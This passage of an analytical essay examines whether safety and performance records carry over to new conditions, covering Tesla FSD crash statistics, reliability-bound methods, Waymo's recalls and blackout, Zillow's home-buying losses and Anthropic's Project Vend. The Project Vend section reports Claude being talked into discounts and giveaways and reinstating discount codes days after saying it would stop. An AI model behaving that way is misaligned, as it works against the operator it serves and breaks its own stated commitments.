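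The comparison behind this eightfold advantage is not like for like. In a letter to the US road-safety regulator (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla counts its own crashes by airbag deployments but takes the national figure from crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them milder. The average US car is also much older than the average Tesla. Tesla says the towing data are the closest match in severity among the government's databases, and that its own manually driven cars are the most direct comparison. Koopman dismissed the company's November 2025 report as "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

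The comparison with Tesla's own cars is much better evidence. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports miles driven and major collisions in North America for January to October 2025. The figures below for manual driving are for cars with active safety features.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles |
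|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial (main through road) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector (busier local street) | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

Over all roads, FSD's rate is 61% lower. Applying its rate on each type of road to the manual mix gives:

0.457 × 0.118 + 0.100 × 0.144 + 0.330 × 0.383 + 0.113 × 0.597 ≈ 0.262

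This is 48% below the manual rate. The correction is much smaller than Goodall's because the two mixes of roads are more alike. It is also better supported, since Tesla published a separate rate for each type of road and nobody had to use a ratio from human drivers.

The table also helps explain the eightfold claim, since much of the advertised advantage exists without FSD. People driving Teslas with active safety features had one major collision about every 2 million miles, three times the distance Tesla gives for the average US driver.

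Some of the remaining 48% could come from selection. Tesla acknowledges that it could not separate the miles by traffic, weather, time of day or difficulty of manoeuvre. If drivers take over in heavy rain, FSD's record leaves out those miles. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within the last five seconds, whereas the regulator's reporting rule uses thirty. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over ten seconds before the impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual. Such effects would have to halve the crash rate to explain the whole difference, which is possible, since road type alone can double it.

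Crash counts can't measure how safe driver assistance is without mileage, which the regulator doesn't require companies to report. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. This was the highest monthly total so far, but totals rise with use even if the crash rate per mile stays the same.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that crashes have increased faster than miles driven. It also reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year. At the 2025 rates, that shift would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7% even if the software got no worse on any type of road, so a much larger rise would need another explanation.

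### What the driver adds to the record

All these figures describe a car and a driver together, so human rescues, such as a driver pulling the car back from a barrier, keep crashes out of the record. In simplified form:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to correct

Suppose one car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its drivers correct all but 0.2% of them. Another makes one every million miles, but its drivers have stopped paying much attention and miss 20%. If every uncorrected error leads to a crash, both cars crash once every 5 million miles. Their crash records would look the same, even though the first car would crash a hundred times as often as the second without drivers.

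The driver's contribution can also change as the car improves. If Bainbridge's point about control-room operators holds for drivers, they may catch a smaller share of the car's errors as those errors become rarer.

Tesla openly lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for FSD's low collision rates. The joint record of driver and software is the right one for deciding whether to allow supervised driving.

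How often drivers take over provides some evidence about how well the car itself drives. Tesla reports that drivers disengaged FSD less often as collision rates off the highway fell between 2024 and 2025. If drivers were stepping in less and also crashing less, the car was probably making fewer errors. But we can't tell from these figures how often it would have crashed if drivers hadn't stepped in.

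Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of driving data, up from the 6 billion he had suggested earlier, according to Electrek. The extra miles may well help train the system, but supervised miles can't replace miles with nobody at the wheel as evidence of safety. Some taxis now drive such miles.

### What a clean record can show

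Reweighting needs a failure rate for every situation in the new profile. When a system has never failed, testers can only put an upper limit on its failure rate. If the true rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounded value of ln(1/0.05). After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.03%.

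That bound holds only for the mix of situations in those runs. Suppose 100 of the runs, or 1%, involved a new kind of situation that will soon become common. The bound for that kind is 3/100, or 3%, a hundred times weaker. If none of the runs involved it, there is no bound, and the system might fail every time.

EVWire (2026) reports that Tesla's FSD had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles in Europe between April and July 2026. The upper bound on its collision rate is 3/26.0, or about 0.12 per million miles. Manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 266.8 million highway miles, or 0.33 per million. FSD drove enough miles to make luck an unlikely explanation for its better result, although drivers supervised it and chose when to use it.

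Before approval, Tesla staff had driven FSD for 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. The upper bound on the rate of such collisions is therefore about 3.8 per million miles. European owners driving manually with active safety features had about 0.28 major collisions per million miles, so they would probably have had no major collision over that distance either.

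The rarer an event is, the more miles it takes to measure its rate. Goodall cites a calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock that 100 cars would have to drive non-stop for 12.5 years to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more fatal crashes per mile than the national average. Tesla's customers have driven far more than that with FSD, 6.5 billion miles, so the number of miles is no longer the main obstacle. But more supervised miles can't show how the system performs in situations that supervised driving leaves out.

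*Proven In Use* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) uses the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, as its classic example of what can happen in this situation. The rocket's designers reused a navigation system from Ariane 4, relying on its good record there. They left in a software function that Ariane 5 did not need in flight, because removing it would have meant requalifying the system. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number that this function calculated from the speed became too large for the software to store. The navigation system and its identical backup both shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. Further successful Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the fault, because Ariane 4 never reached that speed so early in a flight.

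### The rule for "proven in use"

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose malfunction could hurt people. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, lets engineers support a component with evidence from past operation and calls such a component "proven in use". For a component to qualify, as *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains, the software must be exactly the same version throughout, the operating conditions and mix of inputs must match the intended use, and no failure could have gone unnoticed.

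Under the standard, engineers also need about 460,000 hours of operation without a failure to claim with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours. (At 99% confidence, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.6.) One failure per 100,000 hours is the weakest level in the standard for critical hardware.

Even a slight difference in conditions can be reason to reject a record. Software has many sharp decision points, where a tiny change in an input leads to completely different behaviour, so a small change in the mix of inputs can cause a large change in the failure rate.

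In its European evidence, Tesla describes FSD as proven in use on every type of road. FSD doesn't meet the standard's conditions for that, since it had collisions and Tesla issued major new versions during the period. But applying those conditions strictly can discard useful information. On urban collectors, FSD's major-collision rate fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, and Tesla attributes such improvements to software updates. A forecast based on the older versions would have been too pessimistic about the newer one.

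Removing a safety driver is a hard case for the rule. Koopman, Kane and Black liken a temporary safety backup to training wheels on a child's bicycle, which parents remove once the child has ridden safely for long enough. In self-driving cars, the backup is usually a human safety driver, and removing that person changes the operating conditions even if the car, software and roads stay the same.

### Rescaling a bound for a new profile

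If the new profile is known, engineers don't have to throw the old record away. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a way to adjust the bound for systems such as those that shut down nuclear reactors. They divide the situations into classes and assume that the system has passed every test:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest value, over all classes, of (future share of the class ÷ number of tests of the class)

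In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes, but only 6 tests are from the rarest class. If future cases have the same mix of classes as the tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% of cases to 10.2%, the bound rises to about 5%, or 4% when calculated exactly. Adding 300 clean tests of that class lowers the bound to 0.22%.

Testers can also make the bound hold for any profile by testing each class as heavily as if it were the only one, since no class can make up more than 100% of future cases. In the example, this requires 3,000 clean tests of each of the five classes, or 15,000 in total. The bound still depends on the testers having listed every class.

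An older method is based on how often each part of a program runs. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), Bishop considers a program with N faults, each fixed as soon as it causes a failure. After T tests, the chance of failure on the next one is less than N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The worst faults are those that cause failures moderately often, because testing tends to find the ones that cause frequent failures, and the ones that rarely cause failures add little risk.

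When the profile changes, Bishop multiplies that bound by a scale factor:

scale factor = sum over all parts of the program of (the part's share of the code × how often it runs in the new profile ÷ how often it ran in testing)

For example, a program might always run an opening part and then one of two branches, with all three parts the same length. If the tests used each branch half the time, the scale factor is 1 no matter how often each branch is used later. If the tests used one branch 99% of the time and the program later uses both equally, the factor is 17.

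Bishop calls the first kind of testing "fair" because it exercises each branch in proportion to the amount of code the branch contains. With perfectly fair tests, the original bound holds for any profile. Loops, shared code and linked decisions usually make such tests impossible in real programs. But if engineers know how often, at most, each part can run, they can calculate a larger bound that holds for any profile.

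Bishop tried the method on a reactor-protection program with 12 known faults. The bound on the program's failure rate rose 346-fold when it was tested with mostly mid-range inputs and then used with mostly extreme ones. If the test inputs were instead spread evenly over the range, the worst change he tried raised the bound by only about a fifth, and the bound for any possible input profile was 6.6 times the original. In simulated switches between evenly spread and mid-range inputs, the failure rates stayed within the rescaled bounds.

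The method depends on a new mix of inputs changing which code runs. That assumption is reasonable for a program with many branches, but much less so for a neural network like the one at the core of FSD. Such a network does much the same arithmetic for an empty road as for an overturned lorry, so how much each part is used may barely change even when the failure rate changes a lot. Engineers can still divide road situations into classes and test each class, but the resulting bound won't cover situations nobody thought to list.

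## Driverless taxis: new cities, a blackout and closed freeways

Waymo's taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, so their crash record, unlike Tesla's, doesn't depend on an attentive driver. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs a Level 4 service, in which the car does all the driving within set limits on place, road and weather. Autor and colleagues classed city driving as nonroutine, but Waymo's cars now do it with fewer crashes than people have. This is probably the strongest evidence that machines can safely take over a task long done by people. Waymo keeps adding cities and kinds of road, so its service is also a good test of how well a past safety record predicts safety in new conditions.

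### Widening the service in steps

Waymo began testing cars without a safety driver in Phoenix in 2017. In 2018, California gave it the state's first permit for such tests (Automotive Fleet, *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2018). The permit allowed driving by day and night, in fog and light rain, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in California until it had further permits, including one that the state's motor vehicle department issued in 2021 (California DMV, 2021).

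The public service opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Driverless cars stayed off freeways throughout that period. Freeway rides began only in November 2025 (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). A year later, Waymo offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

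Waymo sometimes narrows the limits again. It recalled its fleet in May 2026 after some of its cars drove onto flooded roads. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the interim fix was to tighten the weather limits and update the maps. Keeping cars parked during storms protects passengers, but it also means the record includes fewer miles driven in storms.

Regulators require far fewer test miles than it takes to measure a crash rate. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that, under California rules approved in April 2026, a company must test ordinary-sized vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to open a service. People in Waymo's cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A car that crashed at the same rate would have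 about an 82% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash. The required mileage can expose a very bad system, but it takes a much longer record to show that a system is safer than a human driver.

### Fifty million miles in four cities

The best independent study of that longer record is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The table shows crashes per million miles.

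| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result, which IIHS's news release rounds to 4%, means very little because Waymo had only two crashes there. It would have had 1.9 at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

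The overall figure compares different mixes of cities, since Phoenix accounted for 56% of Waymo's miles but only 43% of the human miles. At each city's human crash rate, people driving Waymo's miles would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, so adjusting for the mix of cities changes the overall figure almost not at all.

In these figures, Waymo's early crash rate predicted its later one fairly well. From 2021 to 2023, its cars had 17 crashes in 10 million miles. At that rate they would have had 68 in 2024, when they drove four times as many miles, but they had 47. The rate in one city also predicted the rate in others fairly well. At the Phoenix rate, Waymo would have had about 18 crashes in San Francisco and 6 in Los Angeles, and it actually had 25 and 6. A forecast for San Francisco based on Phoenix would have somewhat underestimated Waymo's crash rate, but correctly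 predicted that it would be lower than the human rate.

The result depends on a judgement about which crashes to count. Federal rules made companies report even trivial contact, but people don't report about half of all crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars, they classed 25 as reportable and 39 as possibly reportable, and counted both groups. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly dismissed about 128 of the other 308, which seems unlikely.

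Differences in where the cars drove are harder to rule out. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where about 20% of the human crashes happened. Nobody has published the mileage at each speed limit, so the correction that worked for Tesla's road types isn't possible here. The human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other surrounding places where Waymo didn't operate. If the dense city has more crashes per mile than the area around it, Waymo's true advantage there is larger than 35%.

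The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is the right comparison for predicting what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary car trips. A city that uses them to replace sober professional drivers should expect a smaller safety gain.

### Waymo's own figures and deaths

Waymo's own figures from September 2026 cover 271 million miles. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Teoh and colleagues describe two ways that Waymo's published studies build the human benchmark from police records. One adds an estimate of unreported crashes, assuming that they resemble the minor crashes Waymo has to report. The other counts only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that cause serious injury or set off an airbag. A claim about serious crashes avoids most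 of the reporting problem, but it is based on fewer crashes.

The 68% and 95% figures may be compatible. In the IIHS data, Waymo's advantage was already larger for crashes with injuries, at 81%. A careful driver can avoid hitting others much more easily than being hit. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Part of Waymo's advantage in injuries arises because nearly half of its cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

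Deaths are too rare for the IIHS study to measure. Human drivers in these areas had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so the absence of fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles is weak evidence. At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, which is enough for a rough comparison.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers worsened existing traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service, had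 the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. A hypothetical example shows why they could fail in a large one. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten remote staff, who together can answer 600 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every ten hours, so the staff receive 100 an hour and answer nearly all of them promptly.

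In a blackout, each car sends a request after every half hour of driving. If every car kept moving, the staff would receive 2,000 requests an hour. They can answer only 600, so cars stop and wait until few enough are moving for the staff to keep up:

300 moving cars × 2 requests per hour = 600 requests per hour

The other 700 cars are stopped in the street, and each waits about 70 minutes for an answer. If this lasts six hours, the staff answer about 3,600 requests late. They answer roughly 880,000 requests a year, so the annual record would show that 99.6% were answered promptly.

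A per-trip failure rate has the same weakness, because it doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. If they get stuck independently, there will be about one stuck car a day and almost never ten. If a common cause stops them all together, the city might have no stuck cars for three years and then 1,000 in an afternoon. Both cases average one a day, but traffic can get round one stopped car, whereas hundreds can block a fire engine.

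The 3/n bound is also weaker when failures happen together, because it assumes independent trials. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that one car can cross one dark junction, but they amount to a single trial of how a whole fleet copes with a citywide blackout.

Each Tesla has its own driver to step in, but Waymo's cars share a pool of staff, so help becomes scarce when many cars need it at once.

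After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. According to Sierra Daily News, California's 2026 rules set new standards for remote staff and let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. These changes should help in the next power cut. But an earthquake or a mobile network failure could also affect every car at once, and information about power cuts may not help much with those.

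### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's difficulty on freeways was with lanes that road crews had closed. Freeways look like an easy extension because people crash less often per mile there than on other roads.

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes that may have acted together. The software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, and it failed to recognise the construction zone.

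The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo cars capable of driverless freeway travel. The remedy was new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo resumed some freeway driving on June 25, and by June 29 every driverless car had the update.

Waymo cars continued to enter closed lanes, with eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to the recall documents that Rivers cites. Around the same time, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake highway police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

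California barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on its freeways from November 11. In a statement to KQED, a Bay Area broadcaster, the state's motor vehicle department called the driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited repeated entries into active construction zones. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban still appeared to be in force at the start of December. By then, Waymo had stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, but Rivers reported on November 30 that the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

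The June update didn't solve the problem. Waymo listed 13 entries in April and May and 11 from October 1 to November 9. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, it is unclear whether the rate fell.

Like the problems during the blackout, the entries were clustered in time, with at least 15 of the 24 happening on three days. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a layout, the others that pass it are likely to misread it too. The fleet therefore provides less protection than the same number of independent drivers would.

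### Hand signals and school buses

Waymo issued another recall in November over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would usually assume that an officer who has just told them to stop still wants them to wait. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

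School buses have been a harder problem to fix. In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Some Waymo cars stopped but then moved off too early. Waymo described this fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and said it had already fixed it with an update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

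### How much the rare failures matter

Waymo's defenders can reasonably say that the process worked. The company's crash rate on city streets stayed well below the human rate as it expanded, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in November. A software update also reaches the whole fleet within weeks, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver. This is broadly the filter that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

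The calculation for rare situations also favours Waymo, at least if one counts crashes. If a kind of situation missing from the IIHS record came to make up one mile in every 1,000, Waymo's cars would have to crash about once every 390 miles in that situation to cancel their advantage. Nothing in the recall filings suggests a rate near that.

Critics can answer that the failures follow a pattern. Cones, hand signals, rolling roadblocks and junctions with dead traffic lights all involve people changing the normal rules of the road on the spot, often in ways that no map contains. The selection objection predicts trouble with novel, hard-to-specify tasks like these. The IIHS record couldn't have revealed the freeway problem, because it contained no freeway miles.

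The filter was also weaker than it looks. Waymo returned its cars to freeways in June and kept them there through eight closed-lane incidents in October and early November. It withdrew them nationwide only after California acted.

On balance, the record didn't overstate how safely Waymo drives on ordinary city streets, but it was a poor guide to how reliably the cars would handle closures and emergencies. It is less clear whether it was also a poor guide to safety in those situations. A car that enters a construction zone at freeway speed could kill several workers, so a short run of entries without a collision is little reassurance.

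### Harms that crash statistics leave out

A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds safe miles to the crash record, even if workers had to jump out of its way. So does a car that passes a stopped school bus when no child happens to be crossing. Traffic violations and near misses are much more common than collisions, so they could reveal a fault earlier, but only if someone records them.

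Passengers can also be frightened without being hurt. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

Driverless taxis also cause problems that a count of collisions per mile doesn't include, and these affect people who don't use the taxis. Stalled cars delay buses and ambulances, and police officers have to deal with them during an emergency.

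A crash rate per mile also doesn't account for the miles the taxis add. They drive empty between passengers, and cheap rides may replace walking or public transport. Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the overall benefit. But at a third of the human crash rate, driverless taxis would have to drive more than three times the miles they replaced to have more crashes in total.

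## Buying houses and running a shop: machines that deal with people who gain from their mistakes

Home sellers and shop customers often gain from the other side's mistakes, unlike the road workers whose cones confused Waymo's cars. This makes buying houses and running a shop adversarial tasks. Zillow, a US property website, went from estimating house prices automatically to buying houses. The AI company Anthropic put a language model in charge of a small shop. Both companies added bargaining to a job that machines did dependably.

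### Zillow's estimates and Zillow's offers

Zillow has published automatic estimates of home values, called Zestimates, since 2006. Its annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*) gives a median error of 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes, or about $8,000 and $22,000 on a $300,000 house.

The lower figure depends heavily on information that people supply. Once a home is for sale, Zillow can use the details of the listing, which contain strong clues to the final price. A company that wants to buy a house before its owner lists it does not have those clues, so the higher figure is the relevant one. By July 2025 the error had fallen to 1.83% for listed homes but was still 7.01% for other homes. About one in six estimates for those other homes missed the sale price by more than 20%. Even the higher figure is only a rough guide to Zillow's purchases, because it measures the error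 in the published estimates, not in the prices the company offered.

Zillow bought houses through a service called Zillow Offers. Such companies, known as iBuyers, use a pricing model to make a cash offer within hours, then resell the house on the open market. Zillow sold 5,337 homes this way in 2020 and 15,436 in 2021. In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The division that ran it lost $881 million before tax that year.

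### How an unbiased estimate loses money

Suppose a house is worth $300,000, and the buyer's estimate is equally likely to be $15,000 too high or $15,000 too low. The buyer offers whatever the estimate says. The owner knows what the house is worth, so they accept $315,000 and turn down $285,000. Over many such houses:

average error on all offers = ½ × $15,000 + ½ × (−$15,000) = $0

average error on accepted offers = $15,000

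After 100 offers, the buyer owns about 50 houses and has lost $15,000 on every one of them, or $750,000 in all. A published accuracy record would not reveal this risk, because it would correctly show a typical error of 5% with no bias in either direction.

Owners change the mix of houses a company buys by responding to its pricing errors, whereas the mix of situations Waymo faced in a new city changed for reasons unrelated to its software's weaknesses. This can happen even when owners don't know what their houses are worth. If such an owner asks several companies for offers and takes the highest, the winning company will usually be one that guessed too high.

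The obvious remedy is for the buyer to offer less than its estimate. Suppose owners will take up to $10,800 less than their house is worth to avoid months of viewings. If the buyer subtracts $20,000 from every estimate, its offers are $295,000 and $265,000. Owners accept only the first, and the buyer gains $5,000 before costs on each house it buys.

But this works only while owners will accept a lower price for a quick sale. If ordinary buyers are buying houses within weeks, an owner might give up only $2,000 for speed. The owner would refuse $295,000, and the automated buyer could gain at most $2,000 on a house, which is unlikely to cover the cost of reselling it. The pricing model is equally accurate in both markets.

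### Which houses algorithmic buyers chose

The $10,800 in the example is 3.6% of the price. That is the average discount *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found when comparing iBuyers' purchases with similar local sales in five US housing markets from 2013 to 2018. iBuyers also resold houses for about 1.6% more than other sellers got. Their gross margin was about 5%, before costs such as repairs and financing, so owners' better knowledge didn't stop iBuyers from trading at a profit.

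One reason is that iBuyers avoided houses whose owners knew a lot that the model didn't account for. Buchak and colleagues fitted a simple pricing model to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, noted which kinds of house it priced badly, and then looked at what iBuyers later bought. Even in areas where they were active, iBuyers bought none of the hardest-to-price quarter of houses. They also avoided houses with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. The houses they bought were 20 years old on average, compared with 27 for other sales, and had smaller plots.

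The 5% margin therefore came from the easiest part of the market. A model can account for the number of bedrooms, but it is worse at pricing a fine view or a neglected house next door, and the owner knows about both. Among the houses iBuyers were willing to buy, returns were lower on those that were harder to price.

Buchak and colleagues also built a model of the whole market. In it, iBuyers' share of sales falls from about 5% to just over 1% if they lose the ability to tell sound houses from ones with hidden problems. Perfect valuation would raise their share only to about 20%, partly because an empty house can develop expensive faults before it sells. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the economists who built the model, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% can be enough to attract owners of problem houses and make iBuyers' share collapse. Zillow's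 error for unlisted homes was higher, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

In the model, iBuyers also almost disappear when houses typically sell in 30 days instead of 90. In that faster market, about 80% of the houses they judge sound and buy turn out to have problems. The US market was speeding up in 2021. In June, the typical home found a buyer within 30 days in 67% of metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier.

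Buchak and colleagues conclude that iBuyers should have been shrinking in 2021, and iBuyers other than Zillow appear to have bought less late that year. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). But Buchak and colleagues published their analysis after Zillow had closed its home-buying business, so it explains the failure only in hindsight.

### Other reasons for Zillow's losses

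Zillow blamed its forecasts of the market. An iBuyer has to predict the price at which it will resell a house. Zillow had to do this three to six months ahead, according to remarks by its chief executive, Rich Barton, in Fortune (2021). Inman (2021) reported that Barton told investors "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible".

Zillow's gains and losses support this explanation. Owners who accept only the high offers always cost the buyer money, but a wrong forecast of the market can produce a windfall or a loss, and Zillow had both. On its earnings call, Zillow described a swing from a 5.76% return on the homes it sold to an expected loss of 5% to 7%. It had aimed to stay within 2% either way.

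Zillow's next forecast was also wrong, this time because it was too pessimistic. The company expected to write down the value of its houses by another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Zillow (2022) reported write-downs of $93 million, because houses sold for more than the company had expected.

None of this rules out selection by owners. A fast-rising market could have hidden those losses for a while, since a buyer who overpays by 5% still makes money if prices then rise by 10%.

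A company that wants to grow quickly may also overbid on purpose. Zillow's accounts can't show whether it did, because a write-down looks the same whether Zillow misjudged a house's value, bought from an owner who knew more about the house, or chose to overpay to close more deals. Buchak and colleagues decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded so aggressively.

Overheads also contributed to the loss. Write-downs in 2021 came to $408 million, less than half of the division's loss that year. The division had already lost $320 million in 2020, about $60,000 for each home it sold, which was slightly more per home than in 2021. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow also couldn't renovate and resell houses as fast as it had planned.

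Selection by owners probably added to Zillow's losses, but the evidence is stronger for a misjudged market and high running costs. Zillow could separate the effect of selection from that of misjudging the market by tracking the houses whose owners rejected its offers. If those houses later sold for more, relative to Zillow's estimates, than the ones it bought at the same time, owners were exploiting errors in its estimates.

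### How Zillow Offers left the record

In its 2021 annual report, Zillow said it would eventually list Zillow Offers as a discontinued operation, which separates the service's results from those of the continuing business. It also left the service's sales out of its new measure of customer transactions. This is ordinary accounting and helps investors judge the remaining business. But anyone who looks at Zillow's use of automation today will mostly find the Zestimate, which has published error rates and covers 116 million homes.

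The same thing has happened across the industry. Buchak and colleagues named four iBuyers: Opendoor, Offerpad, RedfinNow and Zillow Offers. Redfin closed its service in 2022, so a survey of the companies still operating in 2026 could include only two of the four, Opendoor and Offerpad.

Neither company is thriving. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Opendoor bought 4,865 homes in the third quarter, about four times as many as a year earlier, but sold only 2,728. The company lost $218 million, including a $53 million reduction in the value of homes it still held. Johansen's *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Offerpad bought fewer homes after mortgage rates rose and had quarterly revenue of $78.1 million. The survivors' results are poor, so survivorship bias hasn't made algorithmic home buying look easy.

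### Claude runs a shop

A vending machine sells a drink at the price on the label, and no customer can talk it into a discount. The person who manages the machine has a harder job. They decide what to stock and how much to charge, reorder goods before they run out, and refuse unreasonable requests.

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

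Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for sensitive items, but it lost money. Some of its mistakes didn't involve hostile customers. It told people to pay into an account that didn't exist, and when someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

Claudius also lost money by bargaining. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes, cutting prices it had already quoted and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off even though they made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it said it would stop offering discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

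### What newer models and procedures changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

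Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They tended to make prices higher and waits longer, but more realistic. It is unclear how much the newer models contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and many customers had grown tired of pestering Claudius for discounts.

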